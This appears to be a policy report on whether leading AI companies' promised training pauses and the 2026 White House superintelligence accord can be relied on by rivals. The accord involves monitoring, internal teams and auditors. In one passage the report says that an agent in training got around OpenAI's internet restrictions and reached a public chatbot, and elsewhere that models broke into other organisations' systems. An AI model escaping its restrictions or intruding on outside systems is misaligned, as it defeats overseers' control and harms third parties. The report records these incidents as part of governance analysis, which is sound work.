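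On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring, which now adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

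OpenAI only partly kept its promise. Many Astra projects stayed paused, but others continued under new security rules. The company had restarted its largest run by the time Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September. OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it did not, and had to work out safeguards for Astra as it went along.

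The second pause began after an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run immediately. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI would restart only after engineers confirmed that they had closed the gap and further attempts to break the system were complete. The pause ended on 1 October, at most 11 days after it began.

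These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost". But neither pause was a deferral, because OpenAI intended to resume as soon as it had fixed particular problems, and 11 days is only about an eighth of the 93-day gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight one.

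OpenAI could also set its own terms for restarting. The strongest check on it is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can block a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. But every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff or had played any part in the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

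### Whether any rival slowed down

Anthropic didn't pause in response to OpenAI's announcement in August. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public, but that "neither is stopping".

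The September pause also had no obvious effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped the first training run and ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Google released new Gemini models in October and November. Release dates are weak evidence about the pace of research, though, because companies usually finish most of the training well before a release.

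Rivals would in any case have had only days to find out about either pause, decide to match it and stop. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after the fact, and IANS reported the September pause only four days before it ended.

Anthropic later moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if its security and safety work isn't good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training.

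The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's delay was a late response to OpenAI. Anthropic described the delay as a precaution and said it wanted to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Both companies had also seen their models break into other organisations' systems that year, so they may have been reacting to the same danger rather than to each other. The difference matters for deferral because a follower needs to know that its stopping would cause the leader to slow down.

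The delay may still be a real sacrifice. Six weeks is almost half of the 93-day lead over the best open-weight model, although Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Tech Trenches also reports Amodei saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up a large part of a lead of several months. This is the best evidence in the record that a leading company will give up some of its lead to be cautious. But Anthropic held back a release, and it may have kept using the model and developing the next one.

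Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. But it concedes that the company's account is more believable because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October filing for a public share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Securities law can therefore make a company's account of what it has done more believable, but it gives much less assurance about what the company will do next, since Anthropic could start pretraining in January without making the filing false.

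At the end of November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If the leading companies can't verify each other's short pauses, they will find it much harder to trust each other to stop permanently.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of checks that they agreed to set up:

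- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of these layers requires a company to stop. A company might have to interrupt a training run to fix a problem, but it didn't promise to, and the accord sets no level of risk at which development must end. The signatories also didn't agree to slow down if another did.

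The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

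On 3 December the companies and the administration set dates for some of these steps. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for introducing the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review whether they are complying.

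These deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor finds. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and doesn't require them to inform rivals or the public. The accord could still be useful later, because an auditor who already understands a company's training systems would be well placed to confirm that it had stopped, if the company asked for this and let the auditor publish the answer.

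### How much a rival could rely on them

The promises do best on having a trigger and worst on having a cost of breach.

| Promise | Clear trigger | Outside judge | Cost of breach | Visible to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: assist a safer project that is ahead | Partly | None named | Reputation, perhaps questions from attorneys general | The promise is, but not OpenAI's view of its rivals |
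| OpenAI: halt at critical capability | Fairly clear | Partly, through the nonprofit's committee | Mainly reputation | Only what OpenAI announces |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards (dropped in 2026) | Partly, but hard to test | None with power to enforce it | Reputation | Partly |
| Anthropic: delays that depend on competitors | Vague | Reviewers who can only comment | Reputation | Partly, through risk reports |
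| White House accord | Clear dates, but no duty to stop | An auditor without power to stop development | No legal penalty | Little beyond the appointments |

OpenAI's promise to halt at critical capability is the best of those covered here, and the only one that has been followed by a halt. But even this promise carries no legal penalty if OpenAI breaks it. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI left it out of the separate Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and with European rules. Anthropic also keeps its most ambitious promises out of the framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations.

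Their newest statements are even weaker. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. On the same day, OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that it wanted every frontier developer to promise the same. Each statement leaves the company to judge whether its condition has been met. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, without specifying where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

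Amodei has proposed legislation that would supply much of what the voluntary promises lack. A public authority could block a company from training or using a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. But Tech Trenches reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, was much narrower. Only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, and it would have had to convince a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.
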